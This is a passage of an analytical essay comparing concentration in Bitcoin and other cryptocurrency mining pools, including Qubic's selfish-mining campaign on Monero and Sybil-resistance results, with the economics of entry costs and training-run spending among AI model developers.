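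Fixed payment has become the norm. In Cong and colleagues' data, about 70 per cent of pools offered contracts under which miners' pay depended on the pool's luck in finding blocks. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* lists 1,031 blocks, about a week's worth, and dates from mid-May 2026, judging by the latest block number. Pools using FPPS, which pays a fixed rate, mined 69 per cent of those blocks. OCEAN, the only pool listed as using PPLNS, under which pay depends on the pool's luck, mined less than 2 per cent.

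### Why sharing risk does not require a large pool

A larger pool finds blocks more often, so its miners' income is steadier. Large pools therefore seem bound to attract more miners and grow larger still. *DECENT-BRM* (2024), for example, attributes the disproportionate size of a few pools to how they reduce risk.

Cong and colleagues argue, however, that a miner can get the same protection by dividing machines among several small pools, much as an investor can reduce risk by buying shares in ten companies without the companies having to merge. The table shows how much luck alone would typically change the four machines' income over 30 days if the pools pass those changes on to their miners.

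| Where the machines mine | Blocks expected in 30 days | Typical variation in income |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.004 | about 1,500% |
| One pool with 1% of the network | 43 | 15% |
| One pool with 3% | 130 | 9% |
| One pool with 30% | 1,296 | 3% |
| Ten pools with 3% each, a tenth of the work in each | 1,296 | 3% |

Miners get almost all the benefit of pooling by joining any pool. Moving from a pool with 3 per cent of the network to one with 30 per cent adds only a modest benefit, which a miner can also get by spreading work across several pools. Cong and colleagues prove that if every miner did this freely, pool sizes would not matter to anyone and competition would drive fees to zero.

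Real pools charge fees, and the paper explains them by assuming that some miners stay in their pool out of inattention, loyalty or a business relationship. Pools compete for the rest. A lower fee draws more machines into mining, which raises difficulty and reduces what every existing machine earns. A large pool takes its percentage from more of those machines, so it loses more when earnings per machine fall, and it sets a higher fee. As a result, it grows more slowly in proportion to its size. The same effect stops a low-cost miner from taking the whole network in the share formula.

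The argument is sound for miners who bear the pool's luck, but FPPS moves the risk to the operator, and an operator does benefit from size. Rosenfeld worked out the reserve that a PPS operator needs to keep the chance of ever going bankrupt below δ, when *B* is the reward for a block and *f* is the fee:

*reserve = B × ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × f)*

With a reward of 3.125 bitcoins, a fee of 2 per cent and a one-in-a-thousand chance of bankruptcy, the reserve is 540 bitcoins, or about $32 million at the price of 27 November. The reserve is the same whatever the pool's size. A pool with 30 per cent of the network would earn that much in fees in 200 days, while a pool with 1 per cent would need more than 16 years. The small pool's bad luck also accumulates more slowly, so it could operate for a while with a smaller reserve, but it would find the guarantee much harder to finance. Cong and colleagues left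 the guarantee out because miners and operators in their model dislike risk equally and so gain nothing by shifting it.

A small pool can avoid the problem by reselling its miners' shares to a larger pool at a fixed price. Rosenfeld described such proxy pools in 2011. The miners see an independent pool, but the larger pool carries the risk and may supply the block templates.

### The evidence on fees and growth

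To test their predictions, Cong and colleagues collected advertised fees from 479 versions of a Bitcoin Wiki page and estimated each pool's size from the blocks it mined each month. Between 2012 and 2018, a pool ten times the size of another charged about 0.37 percentage points more on contracts where miners' earnings depend on the pool's luck. The larger pool's monthly growth rate was also about 7 percentage points lower. In 2017 the five largest pools charged an average of 2.00 per cent on such contracts, against 1.45 per cent for all pools.

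The finding on fees is the stronger of the two. It holds in all three periods the paper examines, although a large pool could also charge more simply because its payments are steadier. The effect on growth shrank over time and was statistically indistinguishable from zero by 2017–2018. Part of that effect may also come from luck, because a small pool that has a lucky month looks bigger than it is and then seems to shrink when its luck returns to normal. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that their growth estimates may have this kind of mechanical bias.

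Advertised fees have probably become a worse guide to what miners pay. Cong and colleagues assumed that everyone on the same contract in a pool pays the same percentage. But Compass Mining (2026) announced in April that its customers would pay SpiderPool 1 per cent instead of the standard 4, because it negotiates for them as a group. If large customers get discounts like this, a pool can advertise a high fee and still charge little to the miners who matter most to its growth.

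### Foundry's rise

Foundry, an American pool, mined its first blocks at the end of 2020, after Cong and colleagues' data end. Within about a year it was the largest pool, with 17 per cent of the network, according to b10c.me's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025). By January 2023 it had reached 30 per cent, which counts against the idea that large pools grow more slowly.

It then stopped growing. Apart from a rise to about 35 per cent in early 2025, its share has stayed close to 30 per cent, and it was 31.6 per cent in the May 2026 table. The largest pool has not grown towards a majority, but it has led the industry far longer than Cong and colleagues' account would suggest.

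I doubt that fees explain much of this. *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy-focused Zcash* (Roberts, 2026) describes how Foundry took advantage of China's crackdown in 2021 and how it helps American mining companies with finance, legal compliance and buying machines. Those services tie customers to the pool, which fits the paper's assumption that some miners don't shop around. Foundry's growth may have plateaued because it ran out of American customers, since the United States has only about 37 per cent of the network and some of its large miners run their own pools.

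Other pools have gained and lost share. AntPool, which belongs to Bitmain, rose from about 10 per cent in 2020 to more than 25 per cent in 2024, but had fallen to 15 per cent by May 2026. Binance Pool had 11.6 per cent of blocks in 2022, according to *Bribe & Fork* (2024), and closed in November 2026.

The next table combines b10c.me's figures for the largest pools with the same calculation for May 2026.

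| Period | Two largest pools | Six largest pools |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | under 30% | under 65% |
| 2019 to 2022 | about 35% | about 75% |
| December 2023 | over 55% | 90% |
| May 2026 | 47% | 84% |

Concentration among pools has fallen since peaking in 2023 but is still well above its level in the years Cong and colleagues studied. With OCEAN's two entries in the May table combined, the HHI is about 1,630, equivalent to six pools of equal size. The Nakamoto coefficient is 3, because Foundry and AntPool together have just under half. It was 4 in March 2019, judging by the shares in *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024), and 2 at the end of 2023.

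### Pools that share templates

These figures are based on the assumption that pools with different names are independent. The developer behind b10c.me noticed that several small pools send their miners templates almost identical to AntPool's, and that some sent out the same invalid work at the same time. These pools are most likely proxies for AntPool. If so, AntPool and its "friends" had about 40 per cent of the network in 2023 and early 2024, more than Foundry. A pool with 40 per cent has a roughly even chance of outpacing the rest of the network over six blocks.

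*Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?* (Kumar, 2026) tested the grouping by examining how pools behaved when the rules for accepting payments changed, using 124,395 blocks from June 2024 to November 2026. AntPool began accepting payments with very low fees in July 2025. All eight of the smaller pools large enough to study made the same change within 11 days of AntPool, one of them slightly before it.

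But seven of the eight never adopted four newer types of transaction that AntPool had accepted since June 2025. If the six other than Luxor, whose membership of the group is the least certain, had behaved like pools outside the group, they would have mined about 1,835 blocks containing one of these types, but they mined none. They therefore can't simply be copying the contents of AntPool's own blocks. Kumar thinks they use older template software, which they either share or run separately. AntPool could be supplying them with templates from an old system while using a newer one itself, but we can't tell from the blocks who operates the software.

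If the group does act as one, it had 26 per cent of the blocks in the May table. Counting it as one pool raises the HHI to about 2,060, equivalent to fewer than five equal pools, and lowers the Nakamoto coefficient to 2. The coefficient is still 2 without Luxor. All seven members in the table, including AntPool, pay by FPPS, as we would expect if small pools need a larger one to carry their risk. This is weak evidence, though, because Foundry and SpiderPool also use FPPS.

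### What operators control

Foundry does no mining itself, so its 31.6 per cent share is work its customers send it. A pool operator decides which payments go into a block and which earlier block to build on. An operator with a majority of the mining power could use its customers' machines to reverse payments or keep someone's payments out of the blockchain, but owners who objected could withdraw their machines.

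Pool operators already use their power over what goes into blocks, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. Kumar found that pools with half of the hash rate were accepting payments with very low fees 43 days before Bitcoin Core, the software most of the network runs, made that the default. They also began mining transactions with large amounts of attached data while 69 per cent of the network's reachable computers still did not pass them on by default. When a change earned pools almost nothing, half of the hash rate took 8 to 20 months to adopt it.

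A miner can leave a pool by changing a setting, without moving or stopping a machine. GHash.io is the best-known test of whether this ease of leaving limits a pool's operator. The pool briefly passed 51 per cent of the network in July 2014, as Cong and colleagues recount, and its operator promised to keep its share below 40 per cent. It soon lost its majority, and no pool has held one for long since. Binance Pool's miners also only had to point their machines at another pool to leave. In the week before it closed, the pool mined one of about 925 blocks, according to CFi.CN's *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026).

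That protection works only if miners notice a problem and are free to leave. They may not notice that their pool is passing on someone else's templates, and leaving one member of the AntPool group for another would change nothing. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026* also describes contracts in which a pool pays immediately for hash rate that the miner will deliver later, and a miner who has already spent the money can't easily switch. An attack that takes a few hours could be over before most miners react.

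Two newer systems would shift the choice of payments from pool operators to miners. DATUM, from the pool OCEAN, lets miners build their own templates while still sharing rewards. Stratum V2, a new version of the protocol that connects machines to pools, has an option called job declaration that lets a miner propose a template to the pool. If most miners used either one, a pool with 30 per cent of the network would still handle 30 per cent of the payouts but would no longer decide what went into the blocks its miners found.

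Few miners build their own templates yet. The first known block made with Stratum V2 job declaration dates from June 2026, and Kumar found both Stratum V2 job declaration and DATUM too small to measure separately. OCEAN mined 1.9 per cent of the blocks in the May table, so DATUM's share there was at most that. Slow adoption is unsurprising, since a miner who builds templates has to run more software and usually earns nothing extra, while the benefit goes to the network as a whole.

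### Why training a model is different

AI developers don't face the kind of luck that leads miners to join pools. Rosenfeld contrasted finding blocks with projects in which each piece of work brings completion closer, and training a model is such a project. A developer halfway through a training run has a half-trained model, whereas a miner who has searched for half the expected time without success has made no progress toward finding a block.

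Developers do take risks, since a training run can go wrong or produce a model that nobody wants. A pool of ten thousand miners reduces each miner's risk by averaging their income over many separate blocks. Combining computing power to train a model doesn't reduce developers' risks in this way, because even if ten companies train it together, they all depend on the same result.

Participants combine their chips because a single training run is too big for any one of them. If a run takes 10,000 chips 60 days, one chip would need more than 1,600 years, even if it could hold the whole model. Luck could not shorten that time, whereas the four mining machines could get lucky and find a block tomorrow.

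Cong and colleagues' way of avoiding large pools therefore has no equivalent in training. A miner who splits the computing power of four machines among ten small pools earns as much on average as in one large pool, but a developer who splits 10,000 chips among ten runs of that size has, after 60 days, ten models that are each only a tenth of the way through training. Participants who want a large model have to commit enough chips to the same run, even if volunteers can connect those chips over the internet.

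## Whether different rules keep mining dispersed

Designers of other cryptocurrencies have tried to prevent concentration by using different rules from Bitcoin's. Most replaced its puzzle with one that suits ordinary computers. This delayed specialized mining chips for years, but mining pools still came to dominate. Theorists have also asked whether a network could pay small miners more per guess than large miners. Such a rule fails if a large miner can pose as many small ones.

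### Puzzles that suit ordinary computers

A Bitcoin ASIC saves so much partly because Bitcoin's puzzle needs almost no memory. A puzzle that needs a lot of memory removes much of this saving, because a specialised chip needs as much memory to solve it as an ordinary one.

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used such a puzzle, called Ethash, from its launch in July 2015 until it abandoned mining in September 2022. For each guess, a machine had to read 64 randomly chosen pieces of 128 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes in total, from a table larger than a gigabyte. A graphics card that reads 256 billion bytes a second could therefore make at most about 31 million guesses a second, however fast its processor was.

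Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom, began with a puzzle called CryptoNight, which works on 2 megabytes of fast memory. *The Risks of WebGL* (2019) points out that this memory takes far more silicon than Bitcoin's SHA-256 circuits. In November 2019 Monero switched to RandomX, which also makes the machine run randomly generated programs for each guess. The programs mix several kinds of arithmetic with branches, where the next step depends on an earlier result. A chip with one fixed circuit can't run them, so a specialised chip has to do most of what an ordinary processor does. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) argues that a puzzle has to exploit the strengths of ordinary processors in this way to resist specialised chips.

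Under the share formula, the choice of puzzle can greatly change how much of the network one miner holds. Suppose ten miners use ordinary computers at a cost of 1, and an eleventh has a specialised chip. The eleventh miner gets 52 per cent of the network if the chip halves its costs, but only 17 per cent if the puzzle limits the saving to 10 per cent.

*Cryptocurrency Egalitarianism* (Karakostas, Kiayias and colleagues, 2019) compared the returns on small and large investments in mining several currencies. It found that ASIC resistance makes the return per dollar more equal, because a richer miner can only buy more of the same hardware. One of its examples is unconvincing, though. It compares a $1,022 Bitcoin machine that earned 10.4 cents an hour after electricity with a $6,000 machine that earned 31.5 cents, and presents the second as an advantage for people who can afford it. The cheaper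 machine earned almost twice as much per dollar of its price.

Their comparison also leaves out rent, cooling and bulk electricity. They acknowledge that these cost less per machine in a large operation, whatever puzzle the miners solve. A household still pays much more per unit of electricity than an industrial miner does. The household's main advantage is that it may already own a suitable computer.

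### Ethereum's chips and pools

Bitmain announced its first Ethereum ASIC, the Antminer E3, in April 2018. It made guesses about as fast as six good graphics cards and used a similar amount of power. By then Ethereum's miners were earning several million dollars a day, roughly a hundred times what Bitcoin's miners earned when the first Bitcoin ASICs appeared in January 2013. Ethash therefore seems to have delayed specialised chips considerably.

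Ethereum's mining algorithm also kept the ASICs' lead small. Bitmain's E9, released in mid-2022, used about 0.8 joules per million guesses, compared with about 2 for an efficient graphics card. Early Bitcoin ASICs had used a fortieth of the energy per guess that a graphics card needed. Ethereum's lead may have stayed small partly because its developers had said for years that they would end mining, which gave chip makers less reason to pay for new designs.

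Ethereum could be mined with graphics cards, but people who mined it on an ordinary processor could not make a profit, according to *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019). Meanwhile, companies such as HIVE filled industrial sites with graphics cards.

Ethereum's pools were concentrated too. *Characterizing relationships between primary miners in Ethereum by analyzing on-chain transactions* (Rincon Silva, 2020) covers all 8.86 million blocks mined between July 2015 and November 2019. Ten addresses, all belonging to pools, mined 76.5 per cent of them, and the largest pool, Ethermine, mined 18.9 per cent. The HHI was 846, or about 940 if F2Pool's two addresses are counted as one. An HHI of 846 is equivalent to about 12 pools of equal size. Concentration at any one time was probably higher, because pools grew and shrank during those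 four years.

Kwon and colleagues compared currencies over a shorter period, the last 10,000 blocks before 15 October 2018. Three addresses had mined at least half of Ethereum's blocks, and four had mined half of Bitcoin's. The difference means little, since Ethereum produced its 10,000 blocks in less than two days, while Bitcoin took about ten weeks. But Ethereum's pools were clearly not much more dispersed than Bitcoin's. Arnosti and Weinberg quote Bitcoin Gold's founders as wanting "to make Bitcoin mining decentralized again", but a single address had mined half of that currency's blocks.

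Miners formed pools on Ethereum for the same reason as on Bitcoin, even though Ethereum's blocks arrived about 40 times as often. A miner with a millionth of the network's hash rate would have found a block about every six months on Ethereum, compared with every 19 years on Bitcoin, but most people would still prefer to be paid every day.

### Monero's repeated rule changes

Bitmain announced an ASIC for CryptoNight, Monero's mining puzzle, in early 2018, and Monero's developers responded on 6 April with an emergency change to the puzzle. According to *On legitimate mining of cryptocurrency in the browser* (2018), the network then lost almost 80 per cent of its hash rate. This led people to suspect that ASICs had been secretly mining Monero before Bitmain's announcement. If they provided most of the missing power, specialised chips had already taken over a network built to exclude them. The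 drop doesn't prove this, because ordinary miners who hadn't updated their software also dropped out of the count.

Monero's developers changed the puzzle twice more before they adopted RandomX. Each change made existing ASICs useless for Monero and discouraged companies from designing new ones. But each one also required almost everyone on the network to install new software at about the same time, so Monero reduced its dependence on chip makers partly by relying more on its developers.

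RandomX has held up better. Bitmain released a machine for it, the Antminer X5, in 2023, but its rated energy use per guess was close to that of good desktop processors. This resistance may not last if the rewards grow. *Lattice* (2026), a proposal for a new currency that uses RandomX, predicts that any puzzle that is profitable enough will eventually attract specialised hardware.

The concentration of Monero's pools is hard to measure because its blocks don't reveal who received the reward, so outsiders mostly depend on figures the pools publish. One pool, MineXMR, had about 44 per cent of the hash rate in early 2022, more than two years after RandomX began. The pool closed later that year.

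A puzzle that any computer can solve also attracts people who hijack other people's computers. *SoK* (2021), a survey of malware that mines cryptocurrency, found that 91 per cent of the samples in one dataset of websites mined Monero. The people who run this malware don't pay for the computers or the electricity, so their costs can be lower than any honest miner's.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

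In August 2025 Qubic, another blockchain project, announced a "51% takeover" of Monero. It had recruited computer owners to mine Monero through its own pool. Qubic reported that it sold the Monero they mined, used some of the money to buy back its own token, QUBIC, and paid bonuses to miners. As long as investors supported the token's price, Qubic could offer miners more than the Monero rewards were worth.

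Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks. They looked for patterns in a field that pools use to vary their guesses, compared the results with records that Monero users collected from Qubic's network, and checked blocks against keys that Qubic disclosed after each week. The users' records confirmed 12,989 of the first 13,000 blocks that Lee and Kim attributed to Qubic.

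Qubic found 23.4 per cent of the blocks over about eleven weeks. Its hourly share approached or exceeded half for a few short periods, but its daily share never reached 51 per cent. The claim of a takeover was therefore true for at most a few hours at a time.

Qubic was also holding back blocks, a tactic called selfish mining. The attacker keeps a new block secret and starts work on the next one while everyone else searches for a block that may be discarded. If the others catch up, the attacker publishes its block and hopes other miners build on it. An attacker needs more than a third of the hash rate to profit if it loses these ties, as Qubic usually did when other miners found the next block. Qubic averaged 28.3 per cent during the ten periods when it appeared to be holding back blocks.

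The tactic lost Qubic money. Across those periods and the gaps that followed them, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4 per cent fewer than Lee and Kim estimate it would have earned by mining honestly. The tactic still disrupted the network, which dropped more blocks and replaced longer stretches of its recent history. Monero's price was about 1 per cent lower at the end of the campaign, while the price of Qubic's own token, QUBIC, had fallen by 43 per cent. Qubic may have wanted publicity more than mining income, and prices can't measure how much that publicity was worth.

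### Why rented computers make a takeover easier

Qubic could pay existing miners instead of buying its own fleet. Monero pays about 432 coins a day, worth roughly $127,000 at the price in mid-October 2025. If a buyer attracted half of the network's computers by paying their owners 10 per cent more than they already earn, it would pay about $70,000 a day and receive coins worth about $63,000. Controlling half of the network would therefore cost about $6,000 a day. In practice, some owners would refuse, and the coins might lose value during an attack.

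The same 10 per cent bonus would cost about $1.3 million a day on Bitcoin at its late November 2026 price. Most of the difference from Monero comes from Bitcoin's size, not its hardware. Because Monero was also a small target, Qubic's campaign is weak evidence about the effect of general-purpose hardware alone.

*The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2019) suggests that Bitcoin has escaped attack partly because its mining machines have no other use. If an attack destroyed confidence in bitcoin, ASICs would become nearly worthless, so their owners have good reason not to rent them to an attacker. The owner of an ordinary computer could still use it for something else. In August 2020 attackers used rented computing power to reverse payments on Ethereum Classic, a much smaller currency whose puzzle was nearly the same as Ethereum's.

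General-purpose hardware also helps defenders, since anyone with a computer can join the honest miners. But defenders have to notice the attack and act together, while an attacker can arrange to rent hardware in advance.

### Why a network can't simply pay small miners more

A network could divide each block's reward among miners instead of giving it all to one winner. It could estimate each miner's computing power by counting easier solutions, as pools do, and then split the reward according to any formula. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) considers the effects of different formulas.

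Suppose one large miner has 100 machines and 100 small miners have one each. The table gives the large miner's share of the reward under three rules.

| Reward depends on | Everyone uses one identity | Large miner poses as 100 miners | Small miners merge into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Its square root | 9.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Its square | 99.0% | 50% | 50% |

The square-root rule favours small miners, but a large miner can get around it by registering each machine under a different name. If one miner has 100 machines and 100 others have one each, the large miner's machines count as 10 and the others' count as 100 in total, so the large miner gets 10/110 of the reward. If it registers its machines separately, they count as 100, and it gets 50 per cent, the same share it would get without the rule.

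The square rule has the opposite problem, because it rewards small miners for merging. They receive a combined 1 per cent if they work separately and 50 per cent if they merge. The first rule is the only one under which miners gain nothing by splitting or merging.

Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for every possible formula, not just these three. They require that rewards are never negative, that the network pays out the whole prize, that names don't affect payment, and that nobody gains by splitting or merging. Only payment in proportion to computing power meets all these conditions. A simplified version of the argument takes three steps:

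1. If neither splitting nor merging ever raises a group's total reward, neither can lower it, because the group could gain by reversing the change. The total must stay the same.
2. Now split every miner into identities with one machine each. Each original miner's total is unchanged. This is true even when the other miners split, because their total stays the same and the prize is fixed.
3. All the identities are now alike except for their names, so each receives the same amount. A miner with 100 of the 200 machines must therefore have been receiving half of the prize from the start.

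*Bitcoin: An Axiomatic Approach and an Impossibility Theorem* (Leshno and Strack, 2020) reaches the same conclusion from three similar conditions: miners are anonymous, gain nothing by consolidating and gain nothing from fake identities. Arnosti and Weinberg conclude that their results on concentration apply to any contest with these properties, not just Bitcoin.

Concentration is a problem for permissionless computing contests in general, but only when the prize is fixed and some contestants have lower costs than others. Proportional rewards don't create those cost differences.

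### A cost for holding several identities

Kwon and colleagues argue that a rule favouring small miners needs a "Sybil cost" to work, meaning that running several identities must cost one person more than it would cost several people to run one each. An ordinary registration fee isn't enough, because a large miner would pay the same for 100 identities as 100 separate miners would. With a high enough Sybil cost, the square-root rule would gradually make miners more equal.

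A network can't charge this cost unless it can tell whether two identities belong to the same person. Checking passports would help, but someone would have to check them, and people would then need approval to mine. A rich miner might also pay other people to register. Networks that pay anonymous volunteers for AI training face the same problem if they want to favour small contributors.

Another possible fix is to cut the total reward as the number of identities rises, so that miners no longer profit from splitting into several identities. Kwon and colleagues point out that miners would then combine under fewer identities to raise the reward.

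Kwon and colleagues also found what looks like identity-splitting. GXChain and Asch used a system in which coin holders elect a fixed group of block producers, who take turns and earn the same amount. On GXChain, one account had created 16 of the 21 active producers and another had created the other 5. The HHI is 476 if each producer is counted separately, but about 6,370 if producers are grouped by the account that created them. On Asch, 80 of the 87 active producers had similar names, had received their starting money from a few shared addresses and had sent coins to the same address at almost the same time. They infer that one person or organisation ran all 80.

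"Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains" argues that a permissionless network without a Sybil cost will almost certainly not reach good decentralization. In one of its calculations, poorer miners who start with 1/10,000 of the richest miner's power have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever matching it. In the Bitcoin pool studied in the paper, the median miner had less than 1/15,000 of the largest miner's power.

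But equality is a much stricter standard than security requires. A network with a hundred owners of about 1 per cent each and thousands of hobbyists would be very unequal, but about 50 of the large owners would have to act together to control it. The theorem gives little reason to think such a network is impossible. Whether one develops depends mainly on how much miners' costs differ and how much cheap power each can get.

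### How rules move concentration between layers

Changing the puzzle mostly affects chip makers. A network could reduce the power of pools by dividing each block's reward among all the miners who worked on it. Chen and colleagues show that this rule meets their conditions even when miners dislike risk, and that no rule awarding the whole reward by lottery can do so. The network would in effect become one large pool without an operator. Miners can already use decentralised pools that work similarly, but Kwon and colleagues report that most avoid them because each miner has to pay to run the full network software.

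Some researchers have proposed puzzles that would let miners in a pool keep the reward for any block they find. Operators could then no longer trust strangers to mine for them, so ordinary pools would probably collapse. Kwon and colleagues expect many people to pay companies to mine for them instead, on machines the companies control. That would move power from pool operators to the owners of large sites. Unlike a pool's miners, these customers would have no machines to move elsewhere.

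## What a training run costs, and what free copying changes

New puzzles and payment rules moved concentration from one part of mining to another, but miners still divided a fixed prize in proportion to their computing power. In AI, by contrast, total revenue can grow, customers pay for a model's quality rather than the computing power behind it, and one developer's published work helps its rivals. AI developers also have to finance a whole training run before they earn anything, whereas a miner can start with one machine.

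### How developers' rewards differ from miners'

A growing prize might seem to leave more room for small competitors, but it can have the opposite effect. Suppose the prize rises with the square root of total effort, so that doubling the effort raises it by 41 per cent. The reasoning behind the share formula then gives:

*xᵢ = 2 × (1 − cᵢ ÷ c∗)*

In the earlier example, where one competitor had a cost of 0.8 and ten had a cost of 1, the new rule raises the low-cost competitor's share of the total from 26 per cent to 44 per cent. New effort now enlarges the prize, so each unit the low-cost competitor adds reduces the earnings of its existing units by less, and it expands further. A larger prize makes room for more competitors mainly when each has to pay a fixed cost to enter, as AI developers do.

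Developers' rewards are also far from proportional to their spending, because few people want a much weaker model. One way to represent this is to raise each developer's spending to a power before dividing the prize, as in the earlier model of economies of scale. If one developer spends $100 million and another $90 million, the second gets 47 per cent of the prize under proportional division, but 26 per cent with a power of 10. Customers also care about price, speed and privacy, so a second-best model can still sell if it is cheap enough.

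In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) calls the adoption of open-weight models "brutally concentrated". So many developers publish them that a typical new model is less and less likely to be tried at all.

Copying has no equivalent in mining. A developer that publishes a training method saves its rivals the cost of finding it. Even when a developer keeps its model closed, anyone with access to the model can collect its answers and train on them.

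### How an entry cost limits the number of developers

Take a contest for a prize *R* among *n* entrants with equal costs. Each has a share of 1/*n*, and a competitor's profit is *R* times the square of its share, so each earns *R*/*n*². Now suppose that each also has to pay a fixed cost *F* to take part. Entry is worthwhile only while *R*/*n*² is at least *F*, which means:

*n ≤ √(R ÷ F)*

The table uses a prize of $10 billion. All its figures are illustrative.

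| Cost of entry | Most entrants the prize can support | Profit of each after the entry cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | none |
| $100 million | 10 | none |
| $1 billion | 3 | $111 million |

In the last row, a fourth entrant would cut everyone's earnings to $625 million, less than the $1 billion each paid to enter. The first row is closer to mining, where $10,000 buys a machine or two. Mining became concentrated because costs differed between miners, but the cost of entry did not keep the number of miners low.

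Because of the square root, doubling the number of entrants takes a prize four times as large or an entry cost a quarter of the size. But the number keeps rising with the prize, so if *F* stayed at $1 billion while the market grew a hundredfold, the limit would rise from 3 developers to 31.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more developers

The economist John Sutton argued that entry costs rise as a market grows if companies can win customers by spending more on quality. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, and a larger market for salt has room for more plants. But a company that sells a branded product can spend more on advertising or research whenever the market grows, and its rivals then have to match it. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. He found that larger markets could be much less concentrated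 in industries with little advertising, but that even the largest markets stayed concentrated in industries that advertised heavily.

A short calculation explains this. Let *R* be the market's total revenue after running costs, and let *s* be the most that any company spends on quality. A newcomer could spend *K* times as much and win a fraction *a* of the revenue with a better product. If no newcomer tries this, it must be unprofitable, so *a* × *R* cannot exceed *K* × *s*, and *s* must be at least *a* × *R* ÷ *K*. The company that spent *s* also has to earn it back. Dividing its revenue by *R* gives:

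*share of the biggest spender ≥ a ÷ K*

The biggest spender's minimum market share does not depend on the size of the market. If doubling the leader's spending would win 40 per cent of the market, the biggest spender must have at least 20 per cent, whether the market is worth $10 billion or $1 trillion. In the larger market, it spends a hundred times as much. Similarly, the minimum size for miners with economies of scale depended on α and not on the prize.

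The argument depends on how much extra spending improves a model. Lambert suggests that the gap between open and closed models may have stayed small because performance rises only with the logarithm of computing power. If a noticeably better model takes ten times the spending, *K* is 10 and the minimum share in the example falls to 4 per cent.

Copying weakens the argument further. Suppose a newcomer wins 40 per cent of the market by spending twice as much as the leader, but rivals match its model after four months and take those customers back. Over a year, the newcomer earns only about 13 per cent of the market's revenue, and the minimum share drops from 20 per cent to under 7.

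So far, the closed side of the industry looks like one of Sutton's concentrated markets. Spending has risen sharply along with revenue, and in February 2026 Lambert counted only four substantial companies selling access to closed models. But the industry is young and chips are scarce, which could also explain the small number.

### What the largest runs cost

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a leading run uses about 25 times as much computation after two years. The cost of a run has grown more slowly because each generation of chips does more work per dollar.

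Few developers publish what a training run cost. The best-known exception is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which reported that the final run for its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, worth $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The table's costs for other models are Epoch AI's estimates of their training computation multiplied by V3's cost per arithmetic operation.

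| Model | Release | Weights | Operations in training | Cost at V3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $35 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | open | 4.3 × 10²³ | $0.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | open | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $845 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $112 million |
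| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |

These cost estimates are rough. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and companies differ in their chips, rents and efficiency. But even errors of a factor of two or three would not close the cost gap between the closed models of 2025 and the open-weight ones.

More computation does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4 scored 147.4 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. That difference is well within the margin of error, even though Grok 4 used about 86 times as much computation. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It scored 150.0 with about 11 times the computation of Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later.

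The computation used in single training runs has also grown unevenly. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI expected growth to return to its earlier trend because companies were still building data centres. Total budgets still kept rising. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, including running models for customers, which was roughly triple the year before.

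### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the research and experiments that came before the run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how large that omission usually is. It compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The figure for OpenAI is an earlier estimate.

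| Company | Period of spending | Computing for R&D | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The companies spent the rest on testing ideas at small scale, generating training data and training models that they never released. A company that wanted to keep pace with Z.ai therefore had to budget closer to $200 million a year than to $6 million, plus salaries and data. With the illustrative prize of $10 billion, there is room for six entrants if entry costs $216 million, but only one if it costs $5 billion.

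Experiments are also where a follower could save most. A leading developer has to test many ideas to find the few that work at scale, while a follower can concentrate on those few. If followers save this way, final runs should take up a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on its video models, whose training costs are very uncertain. Without them, its share would be about 12 per cent, though that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments for those models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

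### How followers save

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference. Its main test is whether a method helps followers more than leaders, because a method that makes both twice as efficient leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

Published methods only partly pass this test. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers followed within months, including DeepSeek, whose R1 needed perhaps a tenth of o1's training computation. But leaders also read the followers' papers and hire their researchers. Even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need about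 three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move further ahead in that time.

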